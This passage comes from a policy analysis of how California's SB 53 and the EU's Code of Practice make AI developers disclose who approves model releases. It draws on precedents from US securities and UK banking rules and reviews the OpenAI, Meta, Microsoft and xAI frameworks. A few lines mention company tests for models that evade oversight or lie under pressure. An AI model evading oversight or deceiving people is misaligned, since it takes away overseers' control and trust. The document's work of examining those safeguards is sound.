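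A company could fully answer the last point and reveal who approves the framework without saying who approves a model's release. These may be different people, since a board might adopt the framework once a year and never vote on a release.

The signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office should therefore know who is responsible for risk about a week before customers can use the model. The five-day deadline also applies to updates, which must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. If the invented company abolished its Risk Committee, the AI Office would learn of the change, and the reason for it, within days of the company approving the new text.

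Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards, and assessing the risks again. SB 53 has no comparable rule, but the Code still lets the signatory set the criteria for acceptable risk and decide which of its people apply them.

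### What the public may read

Signatories do not have to publish the framework they send to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Even then, a signatory must remove material that would undermine its safeguards and may remove sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already on the market. One test is that a model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A company that keeps releasing more capable models would struggle to qualify for this exemption, but the necessity condition applies to every signatory.

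The measure does not specify who judges whether publication is necessary. In practice the signatory must judge first, and the AI Office may disagree later. A company could argue that publishing the names of its committees does nothing to reduce the risk of a biological attack. An outsider could reply that employees, customers and researchers are more likely to notice a failed safeguard if they know whose job it was to check it. The outsider could add that the Code instructs readers to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. This reply has some force, but it supports publishing a short statement of roles more than a complete allocation of responsibilities.

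The Code requires the public summary of a report on a particular model to at least describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. It sets no minimum contents for a summary of the framework, so a signatory could publish one that explains its tests and thresholds at length but leaves out who is responsible for them.

### How the wording compares with SB 53

The two sets of rules differ in what a company must write and in who may read it.

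| Matter | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Roles inside the company | "Internal governance practices", with no roles listed | Four responsibilities, over up to five levels |
| Separating risk from business | No requirement | An executive without core business duties, in the arrangement that counts as compliance |
| Rule on proceeding | None beyond the company's own commitments | Proceed only if the company determines that the risks are acceptable |
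| Account of each decision to proceed | Not required | In a report to the AI Office |
| Who reads the framework | The public, subject to redactions | The AI Office in full; the public may get a summary |
| Changes to the framework | Published with a justification within 30 days, if material | Sent to the AI Office with a changelog within five business days |

The most striking difference from SB 53 is that the Code requires an account of each decision. A signatory must describe to the AI Office how it decided to proceed with a model, including whether outside evaluators' findings informed the decision, and must justify why the risks are acceptable. California's Legislature dropped a comparable requirement to publish reasons from SB 53. A regulator who has both this account and the company's framework can compare the procedure the company promised with the one it reports having followed, but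 members of the public usually cannot.

Confidentiality may make companies franker in what they write. A company that expects journalists and competitors to read every sentence of its published framework has reason to be vague, whereas an official must protect its commercial secrets and can ask follow-up questions.

However, publication reaches readers who know things the AI Office doesn't. If a company publishes a claim that its chief risk officer can block a launch, hundreds of employees can compare it with what they saw happen, but they may never learn of a claim made only to the AI Office. Confidential detail is also useful only if somebody has time to read it. In July 2025, the experts who drafted the chapter praised the AI Office's staff but thought there were too few of them, and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

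SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish a framework, including those that have signed the Code. A signatory that writes one document for both purposes will therefore publish the description of roles that the Code requires, but the public may see only the less detailed document if the developer writes two.

### When oversight and management disagree

Suppose the invented company plans to release a model in ten days. The Chief Risk Officer's team concludes that the safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate. The Head of Research, who owns the risk, has read the same results and thinks they are adequate. The board's Risk Committee is not due to meet for a month.

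The company may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable, but the allocation does not specify who makes the final decision. The Chief Risk Officer might make it because her team conducts the assessments. The Head of Research might make it because managing the risk is his job, in which case the company would record her objection and launch anyway. The chief executive, who is not in the table, might also decide between them. All three arrangements are compatible with Measure 8.1.

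The Code gives the Risk Committee the task of overseeing processes, so it is equally uncertain whether the committee must approve a disputed launch or reads about the dispute afterwards. Company law may give the full board power to overrule its executives, but if the board learns of a disagreement after the launch, it can only order a withdrawal, which is harder than refusing permission.

An allocation under the Code therefore shows who is involved much more clearly than most voluntary frameworks did, but "overseeing", "managing", "supporting" and "monitoring" are not powers to approve or refuse. The invented company could specify who decides in one sentence: "If the Chief Risk Officer and the Head of Research disagree, the company will not release the model until the Risk Committee has voted." A signatory may adopt this rule, but Measure 8.1 does not require it to have any rule for disagreements.

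The AI Office may be able to find out whose view prevailed in a particular case. It receives the company's account of how the company decided to proceed, and signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation to show the AI Office on request. But a company could describe its decision as "the executive team considered all relevant evidence and concluded that the risks were acceptable", which would conceal the Chief Risk Officer's objection. The AI Office would then have to know enough to ask about the objection.

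Some observers doubt that the AI Office gets enough information. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers do not have to disclose, as decisions, their choices about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. This seems too strong for signatories, who must explain their acceptance criteria and justify each decision to proceed. The argument is more persuasive about testing. If the Head of Research ended an evaluation two days early and nobody recorded this as a decision, the Chief Risk Officer might have had nothing to object to, and the file would show agreement. On biological risk, GovAI similarly finds "limited visibility" into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings. Escalation would determine whether a disagreement between the Chief Risk Officer and the Head of Research reached the board.

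The AI Office also depends on companies to describe themselves accurately. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, among other things. Verifying who won an argument inside a company would be harder, since it would probably require meeting minutes, messages between the people involved, or an interview with the Chief Risk Officer.

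## What earlier disclosure laws produced in other industries

Regulators made companies describe how they govern risks before California and the EU did so for AI. Since 2005, most listed companies in the United States have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports, and since 2023 they have also had to say who oversees their cybersecurity. Their chief executives have personally certified financial reports since 2002, and British banks have had to tell regulators which executive is responsible for what since 2016. Companies that had to give a general description mostly wrote in general terms. They were more specific when they had to answer a narrow question, and more candid when somebody outside the company tested the answer.

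### Risk factors in US annual reports

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company's annual report to include a section on the most significant factors that make the company's shares risky. It tells companies to avoid risks that could apply to any company. But it asks only for a description in words, so managers have a lot of discretion over the detail.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how managers used that discretion. They used software to count names of people, places and organisations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money in each risk-factor section, then divided the total by the section's length. "We buy 80 per cent of our chips from TSMC" would score higher than "we depend on a key supplier". In the sections from 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011, about five words in every hundred were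 specific. The sections grew longer over those years, but the specific detail grew more slowly than the rest.

This measure captures little about authority, because it would give the same score to "The Chief Safety Officer may refuse a release" and "The Chief Safety Officer may discuss a release."

Readers did benefit from detail. Share prices moved more in the three days around the filing when the risk section was more specific, although the effect was small (about 0.08 percentage points for a typical difference between companies). Hope and colleagues also collected 627 sets of valuations by Morgan Stanley analysts, who estimate a share's value in a good, a middling and a bad case. The gap between the good and bad cases reliably predicted later price surprises only for companies with specific risk sections. However, companies that spent more on research wrote less specifically, probably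 because they feared helping competitors, and the price effect was significant only among companies that reported no research spending. AI developers spend heavily on research, so their frameworks may also lack detail.

Companies also had legal reasons to be vague. A 1995 US law protects a company's forecasts from shareholder lawsuits if it publishes meaningful warnings alongside them. Congress said boilerplate warnings would not qualify, but *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), which studied 231 annual reports from 144 lawsuits, found that judges were more likely to accept vague or long warnings. Judges were 13.7 per cent less likely to find a fairly vague risk section inadequate than a fairly specific one, and 7.6 per cent less likely to find a long section inadequate than a short one. One judge praised Motorola's warnings partly because they ran to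 more than eight pages. Another accepted wording because it was "virtually identical" to text an appeal court had already approved.

The SEC's staff showed a weaker tendency of the same kind. Across 33,725 annual reports, companies whose wording resembled that of others in their industry were slightly less likely to receive a letter criticising their risk section. These are correlations, and companies with standard wording may have written better risk sections in ways the study could not measure. Still, they support the suspicion that a cautious lawyer would choose the thin paragraph for an SB 53 framework, because wording that has already survived a judge or a regulator is safer than untested wording.

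### What the regulator's letters changed

SEC staff who find a report inadequate send the company a comment letter, and the SEC later publishes the correspondence. Hope and colleagues describe a case in which an SEC accountant told the building-materials company Eagle Materials that its note on how the economy might affect its pension assets was "too broad and generic". He could not see why the risk was specific to that company. This is the same test as replacing a company's name with a competitor's and checking whether the disclosure still fits.

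SEC comment letters change what some companies disclose. *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, which covers comments on all parts of companies' filings, found that more than 17 per cent of cases led to an immediate amendment, and that the gap in information between better and worse informed traders narrowed afterwards. *Relative Risk Revisions and SEC Scrutiny* found that companies disclosed more risk factors after receiving a letter about them.

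Companies can list more risk factors without making them more specific. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* examined a sample of 200 letters, in which the most common complaint was lack of specificity. But 57 letters included a request to add a risk and only seven included a request to remove one, which may help explain why the risk factor sections kept growing.

The best evidence that SEC feedback makes companies' disclosures more specific comes from companies that received no comment letter. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that these companies rewrote more of their risk sections the next year if the SEC had criticised the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the leader, they also added more information about themselves and were then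 less likely to receive a letter of their own. A regulator can therefore influence a whole industry by questioning one prominent company, if the others can find out what the regulator asked.

The improvement had limits. In 2020 the SEC changed its rules to address long, generic risk sections. Deloitte and a research institute at the University of Southern California reviewed 88 early reports under the new rules and concluded that many companies were struggling to follow the spirit of the rules, according to *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

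### Who oversees cybersecurity

The SEC's cybersecurity rule of July 2023 is a closer precedent for SB 53's provision on internal governance. The rule requires listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risk, how their boards oversee it, and which management positions or committees are responsible for it. Companies must also describe how those managers or committees learn of incidents and whether they report to the board.

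*Cybersecurity Overview* (2024), the law firm Gibson Dunn's review of filings by 97 S&P 100 companies, found that 99 per cent listed at least one management position responsible for cybersecurity. In 78 per cent of cases, the list included a chief information security officer. Two-thirds of the companies had delegated the main oversight to a board committee, usually the audit committee. *Unpacking the first wave of Form 10-K cyber disclosures*, a review by the consultancy PwC, found that nearly all companies gave more detail on leadership and board oversight than in previous years.

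The largest study, *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026), covers 3,440 filings from 2024, the first full year. The typical company kept the 26 sentences on cyber risk in its risk factors and added 29 in the new section, so companies had not merely moved old text. A third of the new sentences covered the board's oversight and management's role. But only about 5 per cent of the words named anything specific, much as in the risk sections that Hope and colleagues had studied years before. About 2 per cent of the sentences dealt with escalation, the passing of a problem to a higher level.

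A typical filing identifies who is involved but leaves their powers unclear, so it does not fully answer the five questions for an authority statement. AT&T's filing, for example, described its audit committee's job as "to review and discuss" cyber risks with management. The SEC had not asked companies who could order a vulnerable system offline, or who could overrule the security chief when the head of sales objected, and they had little reason to volunteer this.

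Companies also seem to have consulted one another's filings when writing their own. A company's filings tended to be more specific when those of its closest competitors were. Two-thirds of the companies Gibson Dunn reviewed followed the rule's two-part layout. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, found the filings similar enough to produce a template by giving a large sample to a generative AI system. It published the template in *Reporting Cybersecurity Under New Rules* but warned that it was no substitute for a tailored text.

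Surprisingly, companies that had suffered a cyberattack or had known weaknesses in their computer controls wrote no more, and no more specifically, than others. Larger companies and those with a risk committee on the board were more specific, while those more exposed to lawsuits were less specific. Together, the factors that Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested explained only 16 to 18 per cent of the variation in specificity and similar measures, leaving much to the choices of whoever drafts the text.

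Among 1,204 companies, neither share prices nor trading volumes varied with the length or specificity of the new section. This is weak evidence that the text was useless, because three-day share price movements are a poor test of information about committees, and investors may already have learned what mattered from the separate reports that companies file after a serious incident. Four industry experts told Haapamäki and Sihvonen that the rule was mainly useful inside the companies, which now had to write down who does what.

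Requiring companies to disclose cyber risks may even have made those disclosures less informative. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) reviews research on the SEC's earlier guidance of 2011, which told companies to disclose these risks. Before the guidance, few companies mentioned them, and those that did tended to suffer incidents later. Afterwards many more companies mentioned them, and the link between disclosure and later incidents weakened. Similarly, a promise that only one AI developer makes voluntarily could become less informative once a law leads every developer to make it.

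### Why rules can produce form without substance

Two works of social theory predict results like these. In their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the structures outsiders expect of them, such as a planning department or a safety committee, because these bring legitimacy, whether they help with the work or get in its way. An organisation can then "decouple" the structure from the work by keeping the structure on display, letting staff work in whatever way is practical, and avoiding close checks on whether the two match. The invented Safety Committee that could not realistically refuse an announced launch is decoupled in this sense.

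In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explained why audits can fail to show how well an organisation does its work. Auditors often find it impractical to check the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors look for, the auditors confirm that the records exist, and the public is reassured by a process that reveals little about quality. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI developer's safety committee met, voted and kept minutes without asking whether the committee had the power to refuse what it was asked to approve.

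The political scientist Archon Fung, with Mary Graham and David Weil, was more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argued that disclosure changes conduct when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when the disclosing organisations notice and respond. News of a data breach meets the first condition because investors can sell their shares. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite an earlier review in which about three-quarters of 45 studies found a significant fall in share prices after breaches. It is less clear how an investor should respond to a statement that the audit committee oversees cyber risk.

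Disclosure laws must also penalize false statements, or companies could publish whatever users reward. But penalties can make companies vaguer, as they apparently did for companies exposed to lawsuits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers one way around this problem.

### Sarbanes-Oxley: a named officer and an outside test

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose former bosses claimed not to have known about them. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in those controls. An executive who wilfully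 certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Section 404 adds a requirement that management state every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also test the controls and give its own opinion. Managers may not call the controls effective if they have found even one "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts. A company therefore has to give a conclusion that an outsider may contradict, and can't just write that its senior leaders take controls seriously.

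The resulting disclosures reflected real differences between companies. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007) studied 779 companies that reported material weaknesses between 2002 and 2005 and found that they tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker, more complex or faster growing, all traits one would expect in companies whose controls fail. In the cybersecurity filings, by contrast, what a company wrote was not associated even with whether it had previously been attacked.

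Outside testing seems to have mattered a good deal. Using audit firms' records, Bedard and Graham (2011) found that auditors, not the companies, detected about three-quarters of the control problems still unrepaired at the end of the year. Companies also tended to rate the problems as less severe than the auditors did. This is a problem for any rule that relies on companies to assess their own governance, as SB 53 largely does.

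But some companies still gave empty assurances under the act. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the errors were occurring, and that share fell over time, much as one would expect from Power's argument.

The threat of prison was also hard to carry out. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Several of his former finance chiefs had admitted taking part in a fraud, but he argued that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A superior who has not informed herself, like the one in Aghion and Tirole's model, can still sign a certificate that is true "to my knowledge".

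### British banks' maps of responsibility

The UK tried to close that gap after the financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had pleaded ignorance of misconduct or, when they could not, claimed that everyone had taken part in the decision, so no individual was to blame. The commission called the second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express defence".

The Senior Managers Regime, in force for banks since March 2016, requires regulators' approval before anyone takes up a senior post. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank must also file a map of its governance arrangements, its reporting lines and who holds which responsibility. The regulators publish a list of responsibilities that a bank must assign, so that it cannot leave out awkward ones. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise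 the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The responsibilities map required of British banks goes further than the EU's Code because it must include the chief executive, who needs a statement of responsibilities like every other senior manager. A bank could still hold its chief risk officer responsible for a risk that the chief executive insisted on taking. But an officer who could be fined has good reason to demand a veto, or at least to object in writing.

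Regulators have penalized a few individuals under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 for how he oversaw a supplier before a computer migration that went badly wrong. The authority could pursue him because the bank's papers identified him as responsible.

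It is less certain whether the maps changed everyday decisions. In the authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, but they were answering their own supervisor. Banks file their maps confidentially, so researchers cannot compare the wording as they have with American filings.

### Conditions for specific disclosure

These cases suggest five conditions that make a company's description more specific or more reliable, and SB 53 and the Code meet only some of them.

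| Condition | Evidence | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow question | 99 per cent of the largest US companies named a responsible position when the SEC asked for one | Ten general topics | Four responsibilities and up to five levels |
| Personal certification | US executives must sign; British managers accept responsibilities in writing | Not required | Not required by Commitment 8 |
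| Outside testing | Auditors found about three-quarters of unrepaired control problems | Legislature dropped the audits | External assurance "if available" |
| Feedback from a regulator | Companies added detail after the SEC criticised an industry leader | No set procedure for comments | AI Office can ask questions, usually in private |
| Comparability | Companies' specificity follows that of their competitors | Frameworks are public but have no common format | Common categories, but most frameworks are confidential |

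The evidence for asking narrow questions and giving feedback bears most directly on how specific disclosures are. The evidence for certification is weaker because the act's certificates, audits and criminal penalties arrived within about two years of one another, which makes their effects hard to separate. Certification probably works best when the question has a definite answer, such as whether anyone overruled the safety team this year, because an officer who must certify a vague description has reason to keep it vague.

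Making companies' disclosures comparable can improve or worsen them. Competitors can model theirs on a detailed section from the industry leader, and face some embarrassment if they don't, but they can also copy a bland one written by the leader's lawyers. The SEC's staff appear to notice bland text less when everyone uses it.

### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

SB 53 requires only a handful of AI developers to publish a framework, too few to calculate an industry average or to show statistically that a committee makes a company's text more specific. But because the group is small, one person can read every framework in a week, and a single pointed question from a regulator, if published, would reach every company it applied to.

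False claims are also easier to detect in financial reporting than in AI governance. When a company's accounts are wrong, the money eventually turns out to be missing and the company has to correct them. Rice and Weber used such corrections to identify companies that had wrongly reported that their controls were effective. But a developer that falsely claims its safety committee has power may release ten models without a catastrophe, and nothing in the outcome would expose the claim. Accounting also has detailed standards and a long-established profession to apply them, whereas AI governance has no settled standard for auditing who can stop a model.

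An annual report can describe a bank's or a manufacturer's governance reasonably well for a year, but an AI developer may release several models in that time and reorganise its safety team between them. A yearly certificate would miss most of the decisions it was supposed to cover, so a certificate for each release would be a better equivalent.

British regulators can refuse to let a particular person run a bank's risk department, a power that neither California nor the AI Office has. They also supervise banks continuously, so they can check a bank's responsibilities map against the other documents they hold. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable relationship with AI companies.

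Developers might argue that their need for secrecy makes their case different, but that argument is much weaker for authority statements than for details of cyber defences. A detailed account of a company's defences could help an attacker, and Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that a vague filing may sometimes reflect sensible risk management. But nearly all the companies in Gibson Dunn's review named the position responsible for cybersecurity, apparently without thinking that this made them easier to attack. Knowing that a company's chief risk officer can block a launch would similarly be of little help to someone trying to build a biological weapon.

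## What the frameworks published under the rules say about who decides

Anthropic and xAI published frameworks for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Microsoft and Meta revised their existing frameworks in February and April 2026, OpenAI published a new one in May, and xAI rewrote its own in June. SB 53's requirement on internal governance is broad, and the history of US annual reports suggested that companies would respond in general terms. OpenAI and xAI did, and the documents they wrote for the rules don't identify anyone who approves a model's release. Meta and Microsoft identify the approvers but don't explain when someone more senior could overrule them.

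The companies wrote these documents for somewhat different purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and also the public summary of a separate framework that it keeps under the Code. xAI wrote its December text (xAI, 2025) to comply with SB 53, while the June replacement (xAI, 2026) uses much of the Code's vocabulary. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) updates a voluntary document from 2025, and the company links the changes to SB 53, the Code and New York's similar Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also replaces a voluntary document. Meta has not signed the Code, but its text follows SB 53 in several places, including its promises to explain redactions and to give authorities summaries of its assessments of internal use.

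These four companies are only some of the developers with safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve, including Google DeepMind, Amazon and NVIDIA. Anthropic is unusual in keeping its compliance framework alongside an older voluntary policy.

### Who approves a release

Meta's framework is the clearest about who decides. Two officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, first rate a model's risk as critical, as high, or as moderate or lower, based on tests that staff usually run before adding safeguards. Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed, then examine the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Finally, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" asks for more testing, requires more safeguards, or approves the model for deployment.

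The "or" in that sentence conflicts with the later section on accountability, where Meta makes the Director responsible for carrying out risk assessments, reports and deployments but requires "the approval of the Chief AI Officer" for a deployment. The first passage would let the Director approve a model alone. An outsider can't tell which passage describes what Meta does.

The conflict matters less when the Director objects to a release. If the Director thinks a new model's safeguards are too weak and the Chief AI Officer thinks they are adequate, the first passage lets the Chief AI Officer approve the model alone. The second requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, and Meta gives the Director, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, no express right to refuse. The two passages would lead to different results only if the Director wanted to release a model that the Chief AI Officer had not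 approved, which seems unlikely.

The Director is in a stronger position at the earlier stage, because Meta writes that the Chief AI Officer *and* the Director assign the risk rating. A Director who insisted on "high" could force the company to prove its safeguards before release. But Meta states no rule for resolving a disagreement over the rating, and the Chief AI Officer is the Director's boss. The Chief AI Officer must also ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power. The Code tells signatories to provide much the same resources, but the Director would have to request them from the person whose launch the Director might want to delay.

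Microsoft gives the final decision on deployment to "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)". They receive the results of assessments done before and after safeguards were applied, along with a recommendation to deploy. The people who write the recommendation must argue that the safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The executives must also assess whether these people made "a good faith attempt" to find out everything the model can do.

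This last duty is useful because it requires Microsoft's executives to at least ask whether their subordinates looked hard enough for dangers, whereas the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model approves whatever her informed subordinate proposes. But the executives can delegate that question too. Microsoft sets no minimum rank for delegates, so readers can tell which part of the company holds the decision but not how senior the person deciding will be.

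Microsoft doesn't identify who writes the recommendation to deploy, although that person may have considerable power. Executives decide whether to approve the recommendation, so the risk staff could in principle hold up a launch by refusing to write one. But an executive who wanted the launch could ask someone else to write it, and no rule in the framework would prevent this.

OpenAI's framework mentions many offices but does not identify the one that approves a release. OpenAI writes that if the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" and may be deployed. OpenAI documents why it considers the risks acceptable, "as informed by recommendations" from its Safety Advisory Group and from external experts. It refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on how it governs deployment.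 In the April 2025 version of that document, the advisory group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight.

The section of OpenAI's framework called "Allocation of responsibility for risk management" mostly assigns responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code, and its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". The section helps regulators identify which company to contact, but it is less useful for working out who could stop a model. The Irish directors may be able to keep a model off the EU market, though a subsidiary's board would probably struggle to halt a training run elsewhere in the group.

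OpenAI is much more specific about who may change the framework itself. The Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership may all propose updates. The legal department oversees the process, and material updates then go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish board "for oversight". The framework does not say who may refuse a new model. The Code requires signatories to explain how they update their frameworks, which may be why OpenAI gives so much detail about updates.

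xAI's governance section of June 2026 is two sentences long. The company "maintains internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws", manages risks throughout a model's life, and carries out legal and compliance reviews. OpenAI uses almost the same two sentences in its section on allocating responsibility, and a reader could swap the company names without making either passage false.

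xAI says it designates "risk owners", who must mitigate the risks assigned to them and watch for serious incidents. This resembles the Code's category of ownership, but xAI does not say which posts risk owners hold, whom they report to, or whether they can delay a release.

### The five questions applied

The table applies the five questions for an authority statement to each company's latest text, and adds a row on internal use.

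| Question | OpenAI, May 2026 | Meta, April 2026 | Microsoft, February 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | No approver; refers to its voluntary framework | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Executive Officers for AI governance, or their delegates | No approver; unspecified "risk owners" |
| What decision? | Approval for development, internal use and deployment | Approving deployment, or requiring more tests or safeguards | Approving or rejecting a recommendation to deploy | Whether to proceed with development, sale or use |
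| What trigger? | Risk above "acceptable" levels | A planned deployment; a high or critical rating | A planned deployment; a risk Microsoft cannot mitigate | Risk that is not "acceptable" |
| Who can overrule? | No answer | The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director; no rule for overruling the Chief AI Officer | No specific answer; general board oversight | No answer |
| What record? | A written justification and a model report | A published report with the reasons for deployment | Assessments before and after safeguards, with a recommendation | Documented results of assessments |
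| Internal use? | "In some cases" | Regular assessments, for which the Director is responsible | No separate procedure | Covered by the general rule on use |

Meta's framework is the strongest on recording deployment decisions as well as on who approves them. Meta promises to publish a report with each model it releases, including the "rationale for deployment decisions" for each kind of risk and a description of the internal processes used to recommend the model. California's Legislature removed a similar requirement from SB 53 weeks before the governor signed it. If the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is also Meta's framework under SB 53, as its contents suggest, Meta has promised something the law does not require, and California could penalise the company for breaking that promise.

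The other three companies also keep records but commit to publishing less about how they reached a decision. OpenAI says it documents its justification and publishes details of its assessments in system cards, but it does not promise to publish the justification. Microsoft shares information about a model's capabilities and its risk rating. Its executives receive the recommendation, and an objection from the risk staff would probably appear in it if anyone recorded one.

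### Stopping a model

All four companies promise not to go ahead with a model that is too dangerous. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. Microsoft goes further and says it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Meta will continue developing a model rated critical only if the risks are within acceptable levels. xAI's promise covers development, sale and use, and closely follows the Code's rule on when a signatory may proceed.

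These promises apply to training, which none of SB 53's ten topics expressly covers. Microsoft makes the most concrete promise, which is to test its most advanced models during the first stage of training, at the end of that stage, after later training and before deployment. Testing during training lets the company stop before it has spent the whole training budget.

However, a promise by a company is weaker than a right held by a particular person. Suppose Microsoft's evaluators conclude in March that they cannot make a half-trained model safe enough, and the training team replies that a new safeguard will be ready in May. Microsoft has promised to pause if "we" identify a risk that "we" cannot mitigate. The evaluators and the training team are both part of "we", and the framework doesn't specify whose conclusion counts. The executives' power to make the final decision applies to deployment,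 so it may not settle a dispute during training.

Meta and Microsoft both require approval from a senior manager before a release, which gives that manager the right to refuse it. No company gives this right to a person whose only job is to assess risk, unless Meta's Director can use the risk rating to block a release.

A company can also limit its managers by setting a threshold in advance, as Meta does for hacking. Meta first gives a model simple challenges, which involve breaking into a single, lightly defended target or solving a self-contained puzzle. If the model reaches a success rate of 75 per cent in any category, with ten attempts allowed at each challenge, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not go ahead with the planned deployment until it has completed harder tests. The rule applies without a decision by either officer, and an officer who wanted to launch anyway would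 have to break it openly or change it. The people who choose the challenges gain some influence, since an easier set would make a provisional "high" more likely.

xAI had rules of this kind in December 2025 even though it named no decision-maker. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit seems generous, but an outsider with the test results could check either one. The June text replaced these numbers with general acceptance criteria.

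Numbers matter more when outsiders don't know who is deciding. OpenAI determines whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and xAI's June text describes a similar "overall judgment". This is reasonable, because benchmark scores can mislead and a sensible evaluator would consider other evidence. But outsiders have more reason to know who decides when a company relies on judgment, and OpenAI and xAI are the two companies that do not tell them.

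A company may have to withdraw a model that is already in use. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk. This goes further than SB 53 requires, since the Legislature also dropped a requirement to describe shutdown abilities. The word "may" leaves xAI free not to shut the system down, and the statement does not identify who would give the order. OpenAI refers to "response teams" that investigate and contain incidents, and to an internal plan for how staff escalate problems. The plan probably identifies who is in charge, because a team responding to an emergency would need to know, but OpenAI does not include that part in its framework.

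### Models used only inside the company

Of the four companies' answers to SB 53's topics on internal use, Meta's is the most complete. The company regularly assesses the risk from its own use of its models and, "as appropriate", sends summaries to the authorities. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for these reports. Meta also counts "internal deployment" as a kind of deployment its staff must plan for, so the officers' power to approve deployments seems to cover models that only employees will use. The wording is less clear elsewhere. For chemical and biological risks, for example, Meta promises not to deploy a high-risk model "externally" without strong evidence that its safeguards work.

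OpenAI's coverage is narrower. Its assessment and mitigation processes apply to models it has released to customers, but only "in some cases" to models used internally, where the concern is that a model gets round the company's oversight. OpenAI doesn't explain which cases it means. This could mean that it assesses internal models for the risk that they evade control, but not necessarily for the risk that an employee misuses one to plan a cyberattack. The statute's requirement covers more than evasion of oversight, which it mentions as one example of a risk from internal use.

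xAI's December text contained a sentence that followed the statute closely: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout." It didn't identify who carried out the review. The June text no longer contains that sentence, although xAI's general promise to proceed with the "use" of a model only if the risks are acceptable presumably covers its own use too.

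Microsoft describes no separate procedure for internal use. It assesses its most advanced models throughout training, so it should know something about a model's dangers before staff outside the development team can use the model. But the executives approve a recommendation for "deployment", and the framework leaves unclear whether that includes giving tens of thousands of employees access to a model.

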